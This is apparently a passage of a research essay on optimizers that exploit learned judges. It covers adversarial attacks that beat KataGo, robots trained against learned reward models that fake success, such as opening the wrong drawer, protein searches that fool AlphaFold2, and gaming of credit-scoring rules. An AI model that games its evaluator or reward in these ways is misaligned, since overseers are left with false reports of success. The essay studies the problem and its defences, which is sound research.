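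Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and might well award KataGo the game. Wang and colleagues respond that KataGo had trained under these rules and was configured to use them. When they barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost every game.

Repeating the procedure against this protected version produced a more serious attack. The new program builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. An amateur would see that KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. Its estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. These positions meet the formal conditions for a fooling state because the observation is accurate, *V* is very high and *W* is low.

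The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and used 14% as much computing power. A version trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo won 94% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. The table shows the final attacker's results against KataGo without the passing restriction.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
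|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human once it searches more than 128 positions. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Searching more positions helps KataGo. In ten games that it had lost while searching 1,600 positions per move, it was tested again at its last chance to win. With 500,000 positions, it found a winning move in eight of them. But a later attacker, which had practised against deeper searches, made its decisive move earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games where KataGo searched more deeply, it still chose a losing move after exploring a billion positions.

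The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. Simple, strange strategies, such as playing at random or around the edge of the board, did not work well once KataGo searched even four positions per move. As with the robots, KataGo could handle most unfamiliar behaviour, and training the attacker uncovered behaviour it could not handle.

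People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a strong KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used versions of the attack on several other Go programs. The original attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat.

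If a person can learn the strategy from game records, it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, which makes it unlike a pixel pattern tuned to one network. Separately trained programs share the weakness, which suggests that it comes from something in their training rather than an accident in one network.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring attack, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. This happened even though the ring attack seems easy to defend against, since people can explain to a beginner how to stop it. The last column of the table includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which the new one started.

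| Defended network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
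| Same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on the known ring attack by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

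Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. Against the one from December 2023, they found another ring attack and an unrelated attack. In the second, KataGo gives away two stones where it would need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network's input marks such moves as illegal, so it had the information needed to avoid this mistake.

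The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker against this network. The retraining took 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train the network. The retrained attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

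Tseng and colleagues next spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just faced in more than 95% of games when it searched 256 positions per move. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. The attacker from the ninth round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at the deepest search level they tested.

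A more demanding test used an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It also learned a ring attack, this time with many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave substantial protection against this attacker when KataGo searched further. They also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and the original network won 66% of its games against the later one.

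KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer suggested that the network may have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go. They estimate that with enough search it plays about as well as top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals.

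The transformer was still vulnerable. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it with no further training, and a retrained version won 78%. This is weaker evidence than the other results about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days and the retrained attacker for 2,632, most of which went into training the original attacker. But as further training made the transformer stronger at ordinary Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

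Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings and so never learn to assess them. They note that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing and that training on enough different attacks might remove the weakness. Over the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence did.

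The compute required might fall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a game-playing agent fails. It does not require training an attacker first. Developers could use such a method to collect training examples, but attackers could use it too. The KataGo results apply to networks released up to May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing larger, stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack.

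### From a board to people's lives

In Go, an attacker that could only place stones or pass, like any other player, still reached positions that KataGo misjudged, even though KataGo was playing to win. This is a counterexample to the objection that fooling states would be out of reach because real constraints keep an optimizer away from the inputs a model misjudges. KataGo judges ordinary positions better than any human, but amateurs correctly judge some positions that it gets wrong. This counts against Hibbard's confidence that a recognizer more accurate than any human would not be fooled by something a person could see through.

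Tighter constraints did matter. Although the original ring attacker had trained on small boards, it won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, where there is room to build the ring. Tseng and colleagues expect defence to be easier on smaller boards because there are fewer possible games. This fits the earlier point that a weak optimizer may be unable to reach any fooling state, although 12 by 12 is still a small board.

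KataGo also differs from an evaluator of flourishing in that it plays. Its wrong estimates lead it to build the ring from its own stones and then fail to defend it. An evaluator that only gives scores would neither help an optimizer in this way nor resist it, though the people whose lives it scores could help or resist.

The two optimizers would also be rewarded for different things. Wang and colleagues rewarded their attacker for winning, so it gained only when KataGo's position was actually bad. An optimizer rewarded by an evaluator of flourishing could get a high score by making people's lives better. The Go experiments show that an optimizer can reach misjudged states through permitted actions, but they provide little evidence about whether an optimizer rewarded for a high score would choose those states over good ones.

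The attacker could also practice unusually easily. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, and KataGo did not change while the attacker played it a million times. An optimizer that had to wait for real households to change could not make nearly as many attempts. But Pelrine needed far less practice, because the computer had already found the strategy. An optimizer could likewise do most of its practice in a simulation of people's lives, though that simulation would be much less exact than one of Go.

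Finally, every game of Go ends with a result that anyone can compute from the rules. The attacker used that result to learn which of its games had succeeded, and KataGo's developers used it to choose which positions to add to training. An optimizer seeking only a high score from an evaluator of flourishing would not need such a result, because it could use the score itself to guide its search. But people trying to correct the evaluator would need one, and without it they would have to decide for themselves which high-scoring lives were bad. Even in Go, people disagreed about who had really won the games in which KataGo passed too early.

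## What happens when a system is optimized against a learned judge and the result is then checked?

Unlike the program that beat KataGo, an optimizer scored by a learned evaluator is rewarded for a high score whether or not the result is what the designers wanted. Researchers have tested this with robots, proteins and other designs, measuring the results without relying on the evaluator. About half of the apparent successes were real in some cases, and almost none were in others.

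### A hand in front of the camera

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a way to train robots without a hand-written reward. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

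From one fixed viewpoint, a hand around a ball and a hand in front of a ball look almost the same. The image was accurate but left out depth, so this was partly a failure of observation. OpenAI addressed that failure by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. Still, nobody tampered with the camera or the recording, and moving the hand was enough to earn the reward.

The reward model learned its errors from the people whose choices it was trained on. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) cites a similar result from a task whose true reward the researchers knew. Training on human feedback improved the system's ratings while its actual performance fell, because its behaviour became harder for people to judge.

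### Robots rewarded by a success classifier

More commonly, a user supplies images of the finished task instead of comparisons, and a classifier learns to distinguish them from images of other states, such as those a robot reaches by moving at random. The robot then trains with the logarithm of the probability of success that the classifier assigns as its reward.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) points out that a robot can learn to exploit a classifier that has only been trained to distinguish finished tasks from random movement. As the robot trains, it reaches states that random movement hardly ever reaches, where the classifier's training data doesn't constrain its output. If the classifier wrongly labels one of these states a success, the robot is rewarded for returning to it.

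Their method, VICE, adds the missing failures to the training data as they occur. After each round of practice, it retrains the classifier with the user's images as positive examples and the states the robot just visited as negative ones. A false success therefore loses its high score soon after the robot begins to exploit it.

The robot's real successes also end up among the negatives, which might seem to defeat the purpose. But a real success also appears among the positives. If a kind of state appears equally often in both groups, the classifier gives it a probability of about 50%, while a state that appears only among the negatives falls towards 0%. VICE makes the correction more exact by building the classifier in the form

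*D*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*s*, *a*) / (*p*(*s*, *a*) + *π*(*a* | *s*))

where *D* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* came from the success examples and not from the robot, *π* is the probability that the robot takes that action there, and *p* is the learned quantity that supplies the reward. Once the robot succeeds so reliably that *π* matches *p*, *D* is one half and there is nothing left to correct, so *p* stays high for real successes.

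In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier and 0.64 metres with VICE. When the objective was to reach the goal at least once instead of staying there, the averages were 3.93 and 0.62 metres, so the robot with the fixed classifier typically finished further away than it started. In a simple maze, the fixed classifier worked reasonably well.

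Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tried this on a real robot arm. At regular intervals, their program shows a person the image that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether the task is complete. The robot seeks out high-scoring states, so the errors that matter are false successes, which can only occur among those states. A standard approach, asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, did not work well.

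The robot began with 80 images of success for each task and trained for 90 minutes to four hours. The table gives its success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Robot's own states as negatives | Both | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
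| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 |

A small number of well-chosen labels made a large difference. The questions covered less than half a percent of the robot's steps, and they were easy to answer because a person can tell from a picture whether a mug is on a coaster.

The zeros in the first column don't measure how often the robot fooled the classifier. Singh and colleagues don't report what scores the failed attempts received, and a robot can also fail because its reward gives it too little guidance. In their simulations of opening a door and picking up a ball, robots that received the true success signal also failed in most runs, because they rarely succeeded by chance and so had little to learn from. Fu and colleagues found that VICE brought the four-legged robot closer to its goal than the true signal did, so some of the improvement probably came from a smoother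 reward rather than the removal of false successes.

### Opening the wrong drawer

More recent reward models are vision-language models, which take a video and a written instruction and can score many tasks without separate training for each. Their ordinary mistakes can be large. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. It also gave two out of five to a run in which the robot opened a drawer as instructed.

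Scores can also depend on the wording of the request. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents contradictory rewards for the same robot run when the instruction is paraphrased. Dragan asked a language model whether it would do something that only made people think they were happy if improving their circumstances were very costly. The model said no when asked to answer and explain, because the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when asked for only a yes or a no.

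Optimization can teach a robot to trigger mistakes of this kind regularly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had finished a nut-assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) partly addresses the problem by counting a run as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes in 40 runs that people had labelled. A robot trained against this stricter test may still find runs that pass it wrongly.

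The most informative experiment, in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), used a better evaluator. This was a reward model trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Some training examples paired a recording with the instruction for a different task, and the model learned to give these no credit. Robots that learned using this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that used the best alternative.

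Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, but not the simulator's separate record of how far each drawer had moved. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the already partly open upper drawer further out.

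| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Anyone who checked only the success rate would have thought the training had worked. The effect also carried over to a real robot. In 120 attempts per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

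A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, that rate drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall rate hides this because wrong-drawer attempts were only 17% of the failures. Robometer ranked the rest correctly about 91% of the time, and 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 is about 0.85.

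To explain which behaviours spread, Luo and colleagues treat training as a trade-off between a high score *r* and a penalty, scaled by *β*, for departing from the robot's original behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the original probability of each attempt by *e*^(*r*/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored its group's average and *β* is 0.5, the multipliers are 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.4 for the rest. After rescaling, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured results were 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

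A false success can therefore spread without outscoring a real one, as long as it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces, and most of what an unskilled robot does scores very low. If false successes get the highest scores, stronger optimization makes performance worse. In a restricted version, the robot could only choose among 24 fixed variations of its movements. When one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring variations, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and the success rate fell.

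The explanation also led to correct predictions in a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The robot chose between the cubes by position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues used the scores of the untrained robot's attempts to predict that Robometer would encourage the error in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

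The wrong-drawer result nearly meets the definition of a fooling state. The frames show accurately which drawer is open, and the score is nearly as high as for a real success, but the robot has not done the requested task. It reached this state through an ordinary action on the neighbouring object, without a special pattern or strange position. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher ratings to attempts that had opened the middle one, so it had apparently learned to recognize drawer-opening but not to connect it with the drawer named. Its training examples of wrong behaviour came from different tasks, which may have taught it little about this distinction.

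In the repair shown in the table's last row, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after each attempt. It then renders the frames again for Robometer to score, so moving the upper drawer doesn't raise the arm's score. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and an instruction that names the objects that matter. These results come from only two tasks, and the robots still failed at the drawer most of the time.

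### Proteins that looked right to a predictor

In protein design, the evaluator needs no camera because it receives the molecule's exact sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. AlphaFold2, a neural network, predicts the shape from the sequence and estimates how reliable its prediction is. In a method called hallucination, a program starts with a random sequence, makes small changes and favours those that raise this estimate, until it reaches a sequence with a clearly predicted shape.

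In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) searched this way for proteins in which several identical chains join into a ring. Their score combined two of AlphaFold2's confidence measures with a measure of how evenly the chains were spaced. Chains of 65 to 130 amino acids usually settled into a ring within a few hundred steps.

Wicky and colleagues selected 150 designs that scored above 0.7 on both confidence measures and put the corresponding genes into bacteria. Almost none produced a significant amount of soluble protein. A few were slightly soluble, but none of these had both the right number of chains and the expected internal structure. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, and compared them to the unrealistic images produced by maximizing an image classifier's output.

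They then kept the predicted shapes and discarded the sequences. The companion paper *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* describes ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given shape. They used it to propose 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. The earlier search, which ran for hundreds of steps, had many more opportunities to exploit an error in AlphaFold2 than this check of a few dozen candidates.

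Wicky and colleagues tested 96 redesigned proteins. Of these, 71 (74%) dissolved in large amounts, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre of culture, compared with 9 for the originals. Fifty (52%) were the right size for the intended assembly, and a more exact measurement confirmed that at least 21 (22%) had the right number of chains. The team tried to crystallize 19 designs and obtained seven structures, all very close to the predicted shapes.

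The first search had therefore found many workable shapes but paired them with sequences that could not produce them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two groups had to pass slightly different computer tests before laboratory testing. A quarter of the redesigned proteins also failed to dissolve in large amounts, although all of them had high AlphaFold2 confidence scores.

AlphaFold2 was not built to judge whether a sequence folds. It was trained on known protein structures, where every sequence belongs to a protein that folds. As with a success classifier trained on too few failures, its training did little to make it give low scores to unfamiliar kinds of sequences.

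New sequences may not help if the shape is also wrong. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* describes coiled proteins called β-solenoids that failed in the laboratory despite high confidence from AlphaFold2, possibly because no sequence could form the predicted shapes. The search reached these designs in as few as five rounds, much faster than for other kinds of coil. The authors now suspect that this speed was a sign of trouble, though it looked promising at first.

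A confident prediction can also be right about a protein's shape but omit something else that matters. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, most of the failures occurred because the molecules did not stay separate. A score for one chain contains little information about what many copies will do together.

### Lowering the scores of whatever the search finds

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, treat such failures as a general problem. They consider designers who have a fixed set of past designs with measured results and cannot test new ones during the search. The usual approach is to train a model *f* on the data and then improve a design *x* by repeated small steps in the direction that raises its score fastest:

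*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *η* · ∇*f*(*x*ₖ)

Here *η* is the step size and ∇*f* is the direction of steepest increase. The steps follow the model's errors as readily as real improvements. In one test, each design was the body of a simulated four-legged robot, described by 60 numbers. The best of 128 bodies that this search proposed scored 0.293 on average on the benchmark's scale, while the best body already in the data scored 0.565.

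The same search did well on another task, finding DNA sequences that scored 0.977 for binding to certain proteins, compared with 0.439 for the best sequence in the data. So optimizing against a learned score doesn't always lead to false successes, even with nothing to prevent them.

A conservative objective model minimizes

½ · *E*_D[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)²] + *α* · (*E*_μ[*f*(*x*)] − *E*_D[*f*(*x*)])

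where *E*_D is the average over the past designs, *y* is the measured result, and *E*_μ is the average over the designs that 50 steps of search reach from them. The first part keeps the model accurate on the data. The second lowers the scores of the designs that the search finds and raises those of the past designs, with a strength set by *α*.

If the model could set each design's score separately, the minimum would be at

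*f*(*x*) = *y* − *α* · (*μ*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) − 1)

where *μ*(*x*) and *D*(*x*) are how often *x* occurs among the search results and in the data. With *α* at 0.5, a design that is three times as common in the search results as in the data loses 1 point, while a design that the search never reaches gains 0.5. In a real network, similar designs share their scores to some extent, so the penalty also spreads to designs near those the search found.

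Trabucco and colleagues proved that, on average, the model doesn't overrate the designs the search finds, provided *α* is large enough and true quality changes smoothly from one design to the next. The guarantee covers a search that starts from the past designs and takes no more steps than the search used in training. An optimizer that searches further, or in a different way, may find designs that the model overrates.

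Averaged over seven tasks, the method scored 0.985 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.750 for the plain search and 0.852 for a search against the average of several models. The plain search did slightly better on the DNA task. Judging by the task names, the "true" results in three of the tasks also came from learned models. Scores on those three tasks therefore reflect agreement with a second model, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement.

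VICE also lowers the scores of states the robot finds, but the user's examples protect real successes. A conservative model protects only designs that resemble its data, so it lowers the score of a new design whether the design is bad or excellent. If *α* is too large, the optimizer cannot move away from the data at all. An evaluator of flourishing trained this way would tend to underrate any good way of life that nobody had recorded.

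### Which errors a second judge catches

The cases differ in how much freedom the optimizer had, how much of its output was false and how the researchers found out.

| Case | What limited the optimizer | How often the result was false | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand | The hand's movements, in front of one camera | One reported example, no rate | People who noticed that the hand was not holding the ball |
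| Real arm with a fixed classifier | The arm's movements in up to four hours of practice | All ten trials failed on each task, but for uncertain reasons | The final position of the mug, cloth or book |
| Drawer | Movements close to those the arm already made | 25% in simulation, 24% on the real robot | The position of each drawer |
| Proteins | Sequences that a gene can encode | Nearly all of 150 designs | Laboratory measurements |
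| Four-legged robot body | 60 numbers describing the body | No rate, but results worse than the existing data | A physics simulation |

The protein search had the most freedom and produced the highest share of false successes. Even the shortest chains had more than 10^84 possible sequences, and the search could move to any of them. The drawer robot was limited to movements its arm could make, and it stayed fairly close to behaviour that already worked some of the time. This fits the idea that physical limits make fooling an evaluator less common, but the tasks and evaluators differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

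In the protein case, a second learned model helped identify the designs that failed. Wicky and colleagues ran the designs through an updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor. Its confidence was low for most of the sequences that had failed and high for almost all of the redesigned ones. The failed sequences seem to have scored well because of errors particular to AlphaFold2, like the adversarial examples that Nakkiran built to fool one network and no other.

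A second reward model would not have caught the wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward-8B gave them an average score of 0.95, the same as real successes, and training against it increased them as much as training against the first model did. The two models share a weakness that presumably comes from how such models learn, so their agreement is weak evidence of success. Luo and colleagues could detect the error because the simulator recorded how far each drawer had moved. On the real robot, a person could see from the video which drawer was open.

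## Is a whole human life harder to counterfeit than an object in a photograph?

Looking at the drawers was enough to check whether the robot had opened the right one. No single observation settles whether a person is living well, but a life leaves many more signs than a drawer does, over many years, and most of those signs have to agree. Faking a good life might therefore be harder than producing a real one. The evidence is mostly indirect, because recent tests of wellbeing evaluators have measured their accuracy on people whose lives nobody was changing to raise the score.

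### Existing evaluators of wellbeing

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues gave four language models World Values Survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models' predictions missed people's own answers by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. An ordinary linear regression, which had the advantage of learning from other answers to the same survey, missed by 1.37. All the methods made their largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the language models did especially badly there.

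Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people. The models correctly predicted that average satisfaction rises with income, but made the rise somewhat too steep. Within an income group, their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. Some of this is expected, because a forecaster who lacks information about someone does best by guessing near the average. But a person who is miserable for reasons the profile leaves out will still get about the same score as a contented person with the same profile.

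*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) compares conventional classifiers with language models of the older BERT family. The best conventional classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the best language model was BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes a benchmark for evaluating AI answers rather than human lives. Language models in the role of experts score an AI's answers to 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of flourishing, such as character and virtue.

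None of these four studies let an optimizer change people's circumstances and then checked whether a higher score still meant a better life. Somebody may have run such a test on another evaluator. Accuracy on survey profiles can't replace that test, because an accurate evaluator can still fail when something is optimized against it. Robometer also did well on a standard accuracy test, but a robot trained against it learned to open the wrong drawer.

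### Twenty signs that must agree

A person who has lived well for ten years leaves bank statements, medical records, messages, photographs and friends who remember the same events. All of this evidence has to be consistent. If the person planned a Friday dinner by message, the bank statement should show a payment, and the other guests should remember going. Anyone who forges one piece of evidence has to adjust several others to match, and a longer record requires more adjustments. Past some point, it may be easier to let the person live well than to forge the whole record.

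Some invented figures show how checking for consistency could make a good life harder to fake than to bring about. Suppose that really improving a person's life takes 100 units of effort, and that an evaluator checks 20 signs of a good life, each of which takes 3 units to forge. Forging all of them takes 60 units, so an optimizer that is judged only on its score saves 40 units by forging. Now suppose the evaluator also detects when two signs disagree, and that making each pair consistent takes 0.5 units. Twenty signs form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so consistency adds 95 units. Forgery then takes 155 units, and the optimizer does better by improving the person's life.

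For *n* signs, the cost of forgery is

3*n* + 0.5 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of signs, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. With 15 signs, the total for forgery is 97.5, still slightly less than the total for real improvement. With 16 signs, it rises to 108. An attacker has few signs to reconcile in a photographed object and a great many in a life, so on this reasoning a life should be much harder to counterfeit.

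The protection depends on the evaluator having learned how the signs relate. If it detects disagreements in only 60 of the 190 pairs, forgery takes 60 + 30 = 90 units of effort and is again easier than real improvement. The evaluator has to cover more than 80 pairs before real improvement becomes easier. It must also lower the score enough when signs disagree, since otherwise an optimizer can ignore the contradiction.

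A follow-up experiment by Powdthavee gives some idea of how a language model treats contradictions. Powdthavee took the profiles of 2,000 people, 200 from each income group, and made ten versions of each, one for every income position, with everything else unchanged. Some versions must have been contradictory, such as those combining a top income with the hardships of a very poor household. Even though only the income entry changed, the average satisfaction that Claude Sonnet 5 predicted rose strongly with stated income. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because richer people do tend to be more satisfied. The average also doesn't show whether predicted satisfaction rose less for the strangest profiles.

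In people's answers, satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the rich. More encouragingly, the model's predictions kept almost all of this pattern after income was deleted from the profiles, so the remaining entries evidently carried much of the same information. An evaluator needs this kind of overlap to detect a forged sign, but having the information does not ensure that it will lower the score.

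### Paying people to use their phones like the rich

Researchers have measured how hard it is to fake some signs. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated lending apps that use the same kind of data to decide how much credit to offer. It predicted characteristics such as income and performance on an intelligence test, rather than creditworthiness.

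In some weeks, participants received nothing extra for changing their behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. In their model, a person who changes a behaviour by Δ gains *β*Δ, where *β* is the reward per action, and bears a cost of ½*c*Δ², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. The best choice is

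Δ = *β* / *c*

The table gives some of the costs from the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the paper. The last column applies the formula to a reward of one US cent.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Predicted weekly change for a reward of 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
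| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Texts sent on the day with the fewest | 3.03 | 0.3 |
| Calls made on the day with the fewest | 5.77 | 0.2 |

Receiving a call requires someone else's cooperation and costs more than twice as much as making one. Sending and receiving texts cost about the same, perhaps because a friend will readily answer a text. For a few behaviours, such as how much time a person spent near the research centre, the estimated cost runs to millions or billions, which probably means that the rewards produced no measurable change.

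In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it classified as high earners. The standard rule added 0.625 cents per call made and subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent. Participants who did not know the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the wrong direction for both. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. Responses varied so much between people that any of these four changes could be due to chance.

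The effect on the predictions was clearer. Across the three characteristics the researchers tested, showing people the standard rule raised its typical error from $4.00 to $4.93, or by 23%. A second rule, which gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change, had an error of $4.31 when people could see it. The revised analysis by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) also put the increase at 23% for the standard rule, and at 9.3% for the adjusted one.

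This resembles a fooling state, with income in place of flourishing. The phones really made the calls and the app recorded them accurately, but nobody became richer by making them. But the rule was a poor predictor of income to begin with. A dozen phone behaviours together explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the rules that participants faced used at most three behaviours over one week. An evaluator with years of varied evidence would be much harder to fool.

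The experiment could in principle have measured the difficulty of staying consistent, which determines the outcome in the calculation above. The model allows a change in one behaviour to make another easier or harder to change. But the estimates of these effects were too noisy to use, so Björkegren and colleagues set them to zero.

The last two rows of the table offer a partial substitute, because raising the number of texts on the quietest day means sending extra texts throughout the week. If every day is equally quiet, raising that number by one takes seven extra texts, which under the model cost 49 times as much as one. That would put *c* at 49 × 0.035 = 1.7 for texts, compared with an estimate of 3.0, and at 23.5 for calls, compared with 5.8. Keeping up a false sign every day was expensive, but the estimates don't clearly show that it cost more than the repeated actions alone would.

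A rule can also make false signs more informative. Björkegren and colleagues point out that manipulation improves predictions if the people who find it easiest are the ones the rule is meant to identify. Somebody with energy and close friends can easily host a dinner, while somebody depressed and isolated may find it almost impossible. If an evaluator rewarded dinners, hosting one could become better evidence of a good life if people responded for themselves, but not if an optimizer arranged the dinners for everyone.

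### One forgery, many lives

The calculation charged the optimizer in full for each person, but some of the work in a forgery needs doing only once. Suppose the 95 units for consistency pay for working out a set of 20 signs that fit together, while the 60 pay for producing those signs in one person's life. If the optimizer uses the same design for *N* people, each forgery costs

60 + 95/*N*

For two people this is 107.5 each, still more than the 100 for real improvement. It falls to about 92 each for three people and 60.1 for a thousand. Requiring the signs to agree therefore protects one person's record well but gives a large population little protection.

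Lenders have already faced this kind of attacker. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months studying one company's loan approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he understood the company's algorithms, he took $30,000 from it in a day. Participants in the Kenyan experiment who didn't know the rule had no comparable time to study it, and they mostly guessed wrong.

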